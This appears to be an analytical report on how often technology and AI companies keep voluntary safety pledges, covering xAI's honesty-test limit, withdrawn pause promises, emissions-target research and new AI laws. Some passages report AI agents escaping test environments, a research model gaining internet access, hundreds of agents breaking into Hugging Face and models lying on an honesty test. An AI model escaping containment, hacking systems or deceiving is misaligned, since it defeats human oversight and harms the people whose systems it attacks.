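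xAI's rule was the easiest to check because it had a number in it. Under the framework of August 2025, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the honesty test MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, because people use them to carry out tasks and not just to answer questions.

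xAI's position has some merit, since a conversational honesty test may be a poor guide to how a model writes software. But the company should have made that exception when it wrote the rule, seven days earlier. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. From one result, we can't tell whether xAI made the model more honest to meet its own rule, as the pledge intended, or trained it to do better on that particular test.

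xAI's case is the clearest failure of the three, because nobody disputes the score or the limit. I think OpenAI probably breached its framework, though that depends on how one reads it. Google's case should be treated as unresolved. All three accounts come from an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules, though it reported the companies' replies. No independent body was responsible for settling these disputes before the models were released.

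### Four weakened promises to pause

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

Four of the nine companies the institute graded had retreated. Its recommendations urge four of the others, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a full safety framework, so they had no comparable promise to weaken. Four of the five companies with frameworks had therefore retreated. The exception was xAI, whose record on its own limit offers little reassurance.

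The finding needs some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. The phrase "weakened or voided" also combines two different outcomes. In its main recommendations, the institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, not OpenAI or Meta, to restore their pause commitments, which suggests that the four cases were not equally serious. Readers can confirm Anthropic's case by comparing its old and new policies. The finding alone is not enough to establish the other three, which need to be checked against the companies' earlier frameworks.

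According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in the first half of 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. They wanted other well-resourced companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none of them offered to stop first.

### Pauses that no pledge required

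OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection.

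No earlier pledge seems to have required either pause. The September pause followed a failure to contain a model, whereas the rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on a model's capabilities. Counting the pauses as kept pledges would therefore make conditional promises look more reliable than they are. But the pauses do weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop alone. Eleven days is short, but OpenAI lost that time on its most valuable models while its rivals kept working.

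Anthropic followed on 30 November by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had promised something close to this in 2023 and withdrawn the promise in February. Amodei described the steps in his 30 November essay as voluntary. He still considered halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

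The current policy would have required a delay only in the two situations involving competitors, and Anthropic has not said publicly that either had arisen. In version 3.4 it also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it to very little. However, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cites a November *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If so, a capability threshold may have played some role in the pause, but the item gives too little detail to establish that.

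The pause will test two predictions. Mowshowitz wrote in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about the company. Pausing general release costs Anthropic revenue, but it is a smaller step than stopping development, and whether it meets his standard depends mostly on how long it lasts. Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the one he rewrote. So far he seems to be right, since both companies paused although neither had a policy that clearly required it.

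## How often the pledges were kept

The privacy, security, content and AI cases together include 28 pledges with a final outcome, counting the content codes, which had no strict deadline.

| Field | Kept on time | Kept late | Narrowed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (7) | 1: Apple's encrypted backups | 1: Apple's tracking prompt | 2: Meta's default encryption, Apple's Messages warnings | 3: Google's cookie removal, Google's IP Protection, Apple's photo scanning |
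| Security (5) | 3: Zoom's feature freeze, council and webinar | 2: Microsoft's basic authentication, Zoom's report on data requests | 0 | 0 |
| Content (6) | 0 | 1: 24-hour review of hate speech | 4: disinformation code at Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok | 1: disinformation code at Twitter |
| AI companies (10) | 5: Anthropic Roadmap goals | 1: xAI's updated framework | 3: two Anthropic Roadmap goals, OpenAI's computing power | 1: OpenAI's Media Manager |
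| **All (28)** | **9** | **5** | **9** | **5** |

The table leaves out promises too vague or too hidden to score, such as most of the Munich accord. It also leaves out Microsoft's SMTP AUTH change, which is still unfinished, and conditional pledges, including Anthropic's promise to pause. The signatories of the Seoul and CISA pledges are easier to count as groups.

Companies delivered nine of the 28 pledges in full and on time (32%), and 14 in full eventually (50%). Most of these cases are included because they are well known, so neither figure is a base rate.

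The table suggests that how pledges are selected affects the share that appear to have been kept. Sixteen of the 28 pledges come from three lists in which every item that could be scored got a score: Zoom's 90-day plan, Anthropic's Roadmap and the platforms' subscriptions to the disinformation code. Companies kept eight of those 16 on time. The other 12 are individual cases, and only Apple's encrypted backups arrived on time. Some of that gap is due to the difficulty of the work, since holding a weekly webinar is much easier than encrypting Messenger. Selection probably also contributes, because someone choosing memorable pledges one at a time would be unlikely to include items such as Zoom's council of security chiefs.

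The differences between fields are no more reliable. Security appears to have the best record and content the worst, but four of the five security pledges come from Zoom's plan and five of the six content pledges come from one code.

### Four complete groups

Cohorts avoid this problem. Four are available, though each measures something different.

| Cohort | What counts as a success | Successes | Share |
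|---|---|---|---|
| Original Seoul signatories | Company published a full safety framework by 10 February 2025 | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Measures in the EU disinformation code | Service was still signed up in January 2025 | 581 of 845 | 69% |
| First signatories of CISA's pledge | CISA listed a progress report around the one-year deadline | 5 of 68 | 7% |
| Anthropic's Roadmap goals that have ended | Company delivered everything by the first date | 5 of 7 | 71% |

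The four percentages average 51%, while pooling all the items gives 64% (600 of 936), because the EU code supplies nine-tenths of them. Neither is a good measure of how often companies keep their pledges, because success means different things in different rows. In one row it is a company's published document, in another a promise that a company hasn't withdrawn, and in a third a link on a government website.

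The Seoul figure measures whether companies published a framework, not how good it was. The Midas Project, which marked more strictly, put the success rate at 38%. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies do, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

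Few of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline have published a framework since. The same paper counted twelve published frameworks in May 2025, presumably including xAI's draft, and METR still counted twelve that December. The eight companies without one include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

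The EU figure counts a measure as kept if the platform stayed signed up to it, even if the platform did nothing about it. The share kept also varied a lot by subject. Democracy Reporting International's slides show that services kept 95% of their measures on taking part in the code's task force and 89% of those against fake accounts and similar manipulation. Apart from fact-checking, the deepest cuts were to measures on political advertising (45% kept) and on helping researchers (48% kept). The success rate is 69% if we count measures but zero if we count services, because none of the eleven services kept its full list.

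The available evidence gives only a minimum for how many signers of CISA's pledge reported progress. Five of the 68 companies listed in GovCIO's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge* also appear on CISA's page of progress reports: Amazon Web Services, Chainguard, Cloudflare, Fortinet and Microsoft. Adding Okta and Sophos makes seven, or 10%. Even if all of the 15 or so solid reports that Jack Cable mentioned to The Record came from the first 68 companies, they would cover only 22% of that group.

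A company that published nothing fell short of the pledge, because CISA wrote that "progress should be demonstrated in public". But CISA's page is incomplete, so finding out how many published nothing would require searching the websites of all 68 companies. Later signatories can't simply be added to the total, because most still had time left to meet the pledge in April 2025, when Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number of signatories at about 300.

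The Roadmap is the only one of the four that directly measures full delivery by the first date set, but all seven goals come from one company. Without the two small goals due in April 2026, three of the other five were kept, or 60%.

### How much a count of 11 out of 20 shows

Twenty companies signed the Seoul pledge, including four that joined later. Ten certainly kept it by publishing a full framework by the deadline, or 11 if we count Nvidia, whose publication date is uncertain. A group this small leaves a lot of uncertainty about how similar pledges will turn out.

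Suppose we want to use this result to estimate the underlying success rate for pledges of this kind. The calculation has four steps:

1. *Choose a starting point.* Before looking at the results, treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. It has the same effect as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.
2. *Add the real results.* Eleven successes and nine failures bring the totals to 12 and 10. The mean estimate is 12 / 22, or about 55%.
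3. *Measure the spread.* The remaining uncertainty follows a curve called a beta distribution. Its standard deviation is √(0.545 × 0.455 / 23), or about 0.104, where 23 is the total of 22 plus one.
4. *Find the 90% range.* On a bell curve, 90% of the area lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Here that is 1.645 × 0.104, or 0.171, so the range runs from 0.545 − 0.171 to 0.545 + 0.171, or roughly 37% to 72%.

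Treating the beta distribution as a bell curve changes each end of the range by less than a percentage point. Whether Nvidia published on time matters more. If it published late, the count is 10 of 20, the mean falls to 50% and the range becomes 33% to 67%.

The range shows how far the rate in a much larger set of similar pledges could plausibly be from the rate in this one. It doesn't reflect doubt about what the twenty companies did. It is calculated as if each signatory's result were independent of the others.

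The Seoul signatories weren't independent cases, because they agreed to the same text, worked towards the same summit and could read one another's frameworks. Six of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on putting such frameworks into practice. All six met the Seoul deadline, compared with five of the other 14 signatories, counting Nvidia. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found a similar divide, with the forum's six members averaging 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Membership may not have caused the difference, since the forum's members are also among the largest AI developers.

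Because the results cluster like this, the twenty companies provide less information than twenty independent cases would. If they provide only as much as ten independent cases, which is a guess, the 90% range widens to about 31% to 77%. The 55% average also describes neither group well. A forecaster considering a new pledge from Microsoft would learn more from the six members than from all twenty signatories.

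### A thousand emissions targets

Jiang and colleagues followed the emissions targets of 1,041 firms to their 2020 deadline, a group far larger than any set of technology pledges. The data came from CDP, which collects companies' answers to an annual environmental questionnaire. The researchers chose targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. On average, firms had promised a cut of about 24%.

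The researchers counted a target as achieved if the firm reported reaching it, even before 2020. They counted it as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021 but had not reached it, and as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before then without having reached it. They classified a firm with several targets as failed if it failed any one of them.

| Outcome | All firms | Information technology | Communication services |
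|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 68 (67%) | 33 (63%) |
| Failed | 88 (8%) | 8 (8%) | 1 (2%) |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 26 (25%) | 18 (35%) |

Technology firms did slightly better than average. In communication services, the stock-market sector that includes Meta and Google's parent company, 18 targets disappeared for each failure a company admitted. Only 15% of the firms whose targets disappeared stopped reporting in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances.

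Firms faced few consequences for missing their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the miss. Share prices did not react significantly in the three days around the news. For failed firms as a whole, the researchers also found no significant decline in media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no significant increase in pressure from shareholder proposals. However, firms that missed unambitious targets got lower environmental scores from the ratings company MSCI.

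After companies announced targets, by contrast, their media coverage became more positive and their environmental ratings rose. The media covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no penalty if it missed it.

Publicity may lead investors to penalize missed targets. After news headlines reported that FedEx and Kraft Heinz had missed theirs, the companies' shares fell about 4% and 6% over roughly two weeks, relative to what the market would have predicted. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines caused either outcome. If they did, the companies penalized were those that had admitted missing their targets, while companies that stopped mentioning theirs avoided the penalty.

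Technology pledges can disappear in the same way. Companies that break them probably also face little reaction, at least for promises that get more attention when a company makes them than when they fall due. But journalists follow leading AI companies more closely than they follow most firms' emissions.

Jiang and colleagues also found that firms setting targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. Likewise, the companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 scored lower than the original seven. As a type of pledge becomes common, less committed companies may sign up, so the record of early signers can overstate how reliable later ones are. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of the targets are at risk.

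The 61% figure should not be applied directly to AI safety. Emissions targets are numerical, firms had years to meet them, and many ways of cutting emissions were already well understood. An AI company may promise a security system that nobody has built. The firms in the study also reported their own progress, and they were larger and had better environmental records than other firms that reported to CDP. The study left out firms that stopped answering the questionnaire and had no category for targets met late, so a firm that reached its 2020 target in 2022 does not count as a success.

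### Two ranges for a typical pledge

These results support a rough estimate that large companies deliver 35% to 60% of their pledges *on time and in full*. The lower end is close to the 38% of original Seoul signatories that passed the strict marking. The combined table gives a slightly lower figure, 32%, but it probably overrepresents failures. The upper end is close to the share of original Seoul signatories that published a full framework by the deadline (56%), the share of Roadmap goals met when the two easiest are excluded (60%), and the share of firms that met their emissions targets (61%). The full Roadmap figure of 71% is above the range, but it comes from only seven goals at one company.

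A reasonable estimate is that companies eventually deliver 60% to 85% of their pledges in some form, including late and narrowed ones. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, or 60%, had published a framework by December 2025. The platforms kept 69% of their measures under the EU code, and four of the five companies stayed in it. In the combined table, companies neither withdrew nor abandoned 23 of the 28 pledges, or 82%. Those 23 include OpenAI's promise of computing power, which the company has narrowed and has not shown that it delivered. Counting that pledge as undelivered lowers the figure to 79%.

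Both ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals, and they apply to pledges specific enough for an outsider to check. They describe a typical pledge, before a forecaster considers who made it, how hard it is to keep or who controls the date. CISA's pledge had little influence on either range because so few of its results are known. If most of the silent signatories did nothing, both ranges are too high for pledges that any company can sign and nobody verifies.

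## Why pledges slip, shrink or disappear

Those ranges describe a typical pledge, but a forecaster who knows what might go wrong with a particular pledge can make a better prediction, because different problems tend to lead to different outcomes. A company that underestimates the work usually delivers late, while one that would lose money by delivering is more likely to reduce the pledge or withdraw it. Most failed pledges had more than one problem, so some of the cases fit several explanations.

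### Optimistic planning

People planning a project tend to imagine how the work will go and pay little attention to how long similar work has taken. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Each student gave three predictions, and the course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

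| Prediction | Average | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (correlation 0.77), but most of the predicted dates were too early.

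In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about possible problems. They mostly blamed earlier delays on outside, temporary causes. Companies explain their delays similarly. Microsoft attributed its first delay in removing basic authentication to the pandemic, and Google gave a new reason each time it postponed the removal of cookies. Each reason may have been true, but a company that treats every delay as a one-off won't make its next date more cautious. When Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience with the current task, the optimistic bias disappeared.

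Students also met deadlines set by other people more often than their own predictions. Of 62 students who had such a deadline for a piece of academic work, 80.6% met it, but only 38.7% finished by the date they had predicted. Companies similarly have a good record under Project Zero's 90-day limit. However, the students' deadlines were 12.9 days away on average and their predictions only 5.9, so they may have met the deadlines more often just because they had more than twice as long.

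*Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that researchers have since found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and professional work. A company's public date differs somewhat from a student's private guess, because managers may add slack to avoid embarrassment or choose an early date for the publicity. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

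Companies that underestimate the work should mostly keep their pledges late, because they still want to deliver. xAI fits this pattern, since it planned to take three months to update its safety framework and took six. Anthropic's automated red-teaming doesn't fit, because it was an uncertain research project and the company finished it early.

### Dependence on regulators, partners and customers

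If a company needs other organisations to act, the slowest of them can hold up the whole project. Each delay also gives the others a reason to wait.

When a pledge requires customers or partners to change something, the outcome depends largely on whether the company can go ahead without them. Microsoft eventually switched off basic authentication for customers who weren't ready, and kept its pledge 27 months late. Google had promised to wait until its replacements for cookies met everyone's needs, and dropped its pledge. Pledges that don't depend on others can also slip. Zoom could have published its report on requests for user data without waiting for customers or partners to change anything, but it was still about six months late.

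### Revenue and competition

A company that loses money by keeping a pledge has a reason to accept weak excuses for delay, and later to reduce or abandon the pledge. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research fits this explanation, because chips used for that research can't serve paying customers. Google's pledge to remove cookies fits less well, since the company might also have gained from removing them. OpenAI's adult mode doesn't fit, because OpenAI shelved it despite expecting customers to want it.

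Competition can make a pledge harder to keep. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead", Gallagher reports. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that AI companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Their prediction deserves more weight than an explanation produced afterwards, but other causes could have led to the same result.

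Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, puts more emphasis on bad design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a public goal motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable. Building filters against dangerous answers was that kind of goal for Anthropic. Protecting its models from state-backed hackers was not, so people pursued solutions that were unlikely to work or hoped that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. On this view, Anthropic would have had trouble with the old policy even if its rivals had been slower.

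Competition tends to lead companies to narrow or drop promises before they fall due, or to make them conditional from the start, as TikTok did with fact-checking. The pauses at OpenAI in September 2026 and at Anthropic in November are exceptions, because both companies stopped some work while their rivals carried on. Competition can also raise standards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's current policy commits it to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

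### Changes of government and management

Companies make some promises partly to please a government, and the benefit can disappear when the government changes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how much the politics of AI safety have shifted. In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models. By 2025 the US government was trying to stop states from regulating them. The government partly reversed course in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House briefly considered compulsory reviews before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

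When the people behind a pledge leave, it usually lapses quietly because nobody is left to ask about it. CISA's Secure by Design pledge nearly lapsed this way when the officials who ran it left before the first deadline. A new owner can end a pledge more abruptly, as when Twitter withdrew from the EU disinformation code under Elon Musk.

The Seoul pledge shows that companies can keep a pledge even after the politics change. Its deadline was a summit held three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and the organisers had replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action". Five companies still published their first frameworks in the final days before the deadline. Karnofsky also denies that a recent political change led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because he thought the prospects for strong regulation had been poor for some time.

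Staff departures can be a sign that a pledge is already failing, as well as a reason it fails. OpenAI broke up its superalignment team after both leaders left, but one of them said the team had already been short of computing power.

### Two public goals in conflict

Some pledges reduce one risk to people but increase another. Encrypting messages protects privacy but can make children less safe, and removing cookies protects privacy but can harm competition. A company that makes such a pledge faces serious objections whether or not it acts, and often delays and then does less than it promised. Meta did this with encryption. Apple faced the same conflict when it planned to scan photos to protect children, and it gave up the plan after objections about privacy.

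Apple's encrypted backups also put evidence out of investigators' reach, yet Apple delivered them on time. That makes it harder to argue that the conflict alone delayed Meta. But Apple announced its backups when they were almost ready, so it may have dealt with the objections before making any promise.

### Vague wording and nobody checking

If a promise is vague, a company can decide afterwards what it meant. If nobody is checking, the company may not have to settle on a meaning at all. The usual result is a pledge that nobody can score, as with most of the Munich accord. Sometimes the company reduces what it promised by reinterpreting it, as OpenAI did when it expanded the kinds of work that could count towards the 20% of computing power it had pledged.

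Nobody created a way to monitor the White House commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The paper recommends that future commitments state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. That would help outsiders recognise a broken promise but wouldn't necessarily prevent one. For example, xAI set a precise limit on how often its models could lie on a particular test, then a week later released a model that exceeded it.

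### How enforcement can lead companies to promise less

A company with an expensive promise can keep it, break it, or withdraw it in advance. A penalty for breaking promises can remedy most of these problems in some cases, but in others it may only push the company to withdraw the promise.

A penalty for breaking a pledge can lead a company to withdraw the pledge instead of keeping it. Suppose keeping a pledge would cost a company $10 million, and withdrawing it would cost $4 million in bad publicity. If nobody enforces the pledge, breaking it costs very little, so the company can leave it in place and do nothing. Then a new law introduces a $50 million fine, with a 40% chance that the company gets caught. Breaking the pledge now costs $20 million on average, so the cheapest choice is to withdraw it before the law takes effect. The company would keep the pledge only if withdrawing it cost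 more than $10 million.

Penalties should therefore work best when companies can't easily leave. Companies can't withdraw from Project Zero's deadline, and they usually meet it. But platforms could freely withdraw from measures in the EU disinformation code, and they cut the number they had signed up to by 31% shortly before the code gained legal status.

A company can also end a commitment by dropping the plan it covers. Google kept its binding commitments to the UK competition regulator on how it would remove cookies, then ended them by deciding not to remove cookies.

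### What the new AI laws require

US and European laws now require some of what AI companies used to promise voluntarily. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most powerful models. The two best-known, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, require large developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, and a voluntary code of practice details how. This comparison of US and EU rules draws on CSIS.

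| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, by a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or one that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same threats | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
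| Outside evaluation | Company must say whether it used any | Same as SB 53 | Code requires it, with exceptions |

Companies covered by SB 53 must also update their frameworks every year and send regulators quarterly summaries, according to Brookings. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government power to check their claims. A company can therefore be penalized for lying about its framework or not following it, but it has a lot of freedom over what the framework says.

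Lawmakers had considered stricter rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after technology companies lobbied against it. New York's legislators also removed compulsory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act.

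Karnofsky's general explanation is that, in the current political environment, it is much easier for governments to require what AI companies already do than what none of them does yet. If he is right, a company that weakens its voluntary practices may also lower the standard that a later law can set. Illinois is a partial exception, because its law requires outside evaluation.

The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. Early in 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year, so the largest fine for one violation would have equalled less than half an hour's revenue. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, that the European Commission had been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines since 2 August. The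 maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

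On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. The suit concerns a July attack in which about 700 of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, and mentions none under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. He says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27.

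No court has ruled on these claims yet. If Bonta wins, companies could face penalties for misleading statements about safety, even if no AI law required them to make those statements. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The lawsuit also asks for court orders and the surrender of profits, which could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

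### Anthropic's separate compliance document

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it mentioned its Responsible Scaling Policy as one of the existing practices that the law would make compulsory (Anthropic, 2025). That policy still contained the promise to pause. On 19 December, 13 days before the law took effect, Anthropic published a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan.

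The Midas Project objects that the new document is "significantly thinner" than the old policy. Gallagher says it sorts risks into tiers but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards for each tier. Anthropic ended up legally bound only by the vague document, not the detailed one. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the binding document, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

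Anthropic says its compliance framework is for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes further than the law or differs from it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the two separate. If everything a company wrote about safety became legally binding, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious parts, and the public would learn less about what it was trying to do.

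The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic dropped from the voluntary policy when it rewrote it in February 2026, according to Williams and Freund. "Thinner" therefore fairly describes what Anthropic binds itself to do about each risk, but not the range of risks covered.

The Responsible Scaling Policy stayed in place when Anthropic published the second document, so no existing pledge was narrowed. But because the second document was the legal compliance plan, Anthropic was changing only a voluntary policy when it dropped the promise to pause two months later. The promise might not have survived even if the old policy had been the legal plan, since Gallagher notes that the law doesn't stop companies from weakening their commitments.

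The separation may protect Anthropic less than its critics fear. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, as well as about whether it follows its framework. A false claim about following the voluntary policy could plausibly break the first part of that ban, though simply failing to follow the policy would not.

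### Which causes the evidence can separate

Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite Anthropic's policy in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law probably didn't prompt Anthropic to drop the pause promise. The law is a much more likely reason for the separate compliance document, which Anthropic wrote specifically to satisfy it. Timing is also the main evidence that the Seoul deadline made some companies publish sooner.

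Comparing similar cases is less conclusive. Microsoft kept its pledge and Google didn't, but Google had both a stricter condition to meet and more money at stake, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

The platforms' cuts to their commitments under the disinformation code are even harder to explain. The new lists came out two days after Trump's inauguration and about five months before the code gained legal status, so politics and the prospect of enforcement could both have played a role. Meta made slightly smaller cuts for WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle the law didn't cover, but this is only weak evidence that the prospect of enforcement led to the cuts.

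Competition, unachievable goals and the cost of stopping all favoured the same decision about Anthropic's promise to pause, and no comparable company kept such a promise under easier conditions. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found Media Manager too difficult to build or never gave it enough people.

Companies' own explanations don't resolve this, because they leave out some causes more often than others. Google, Meta and OpenAI variously cited low use, disagreement in the industry and other priorities, but none said that keeping a promise would have cost too much money. Karnofsky came closest when he wrote that admitting a model had crossed one of the old thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company". A company's silence about revenue is only weak evidence that revenue didn't matter.

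## How to forecast whether an AI pledge will be kept

Knowing why pledges fail helps forecast whether a new AI pledge will be kept only if AI companies behave roughly like the companies in the older record. An AI company could argue that its safety work has little in common with a browser setting or an emissions target. A sceptic could agree and expect AI companies to keep their pledges less often.

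Among the 28 pledges with a final outcome, AI companies kept five of ten on time and other technology companies kept four of 18. These counts don't settle whether AI companies are more likely to keep their pledges, because all five kept pledges came from Anthropic's Roadmap. None of the three pledges from other AI companies was kept in full and on time.

Complete groups are a better comparison. Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories met their deadline (56%), compared with 101 of the 154 technology and communications firms that had emissions targets (66%). If the Seoul companies had been as reliable as those firms, ten or eleven would have succeeded on average, so nine is unremarkable. The tasks were very different, and this doesn't prove that the two groups are equally reliable, but there is no good reason yet to replace the older record with a separate, lower rate for AI.

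### Reasons to expect better or worse from AI companies

Competition is a reason to lower the forecast further, but mostly for pledges to slow down or stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* that the companies created this race by stalling regulation. If he is right, they deserve more blame, but the forecast should be the same.

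There are exceptions even for costly decisions. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, after researchers raised safety concerns, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a machine-written comparison of coverage by 15 outlets. Competition may even help with cheaper promises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026 after Anthropic made the same promise.

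AI companies also change their minds quickly about which safety work is worth doing, so they are more likely to narrow their goals. Such changes contributed to both of the narrowed goals on Anthropic's Roadmap. Companies can also expand their goals, as Anthropic did in October when it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the list of improvements due in July 2027.

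Companies grade themselves, which is more a reason to distrust their reported success rates than to expect them to fail. Before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's commitments had "held up pretty well". If we accept Anthropic's own verdicts and revised dates, it met six of seven Roadmap goals rather than five.

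The Roadmap gives little support to the idea that AI companies will be more reliable because their safety goals often have short deadlines. The six-week goals that Anthropic met were easy. It missed the deadline for a goal due in under three months, but finished one due in more than ten months early.

Committed staff don't seem to justify much optimism either. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Many people at these companies therefore care about the goal, but no company can deliver what they asked for on its own.

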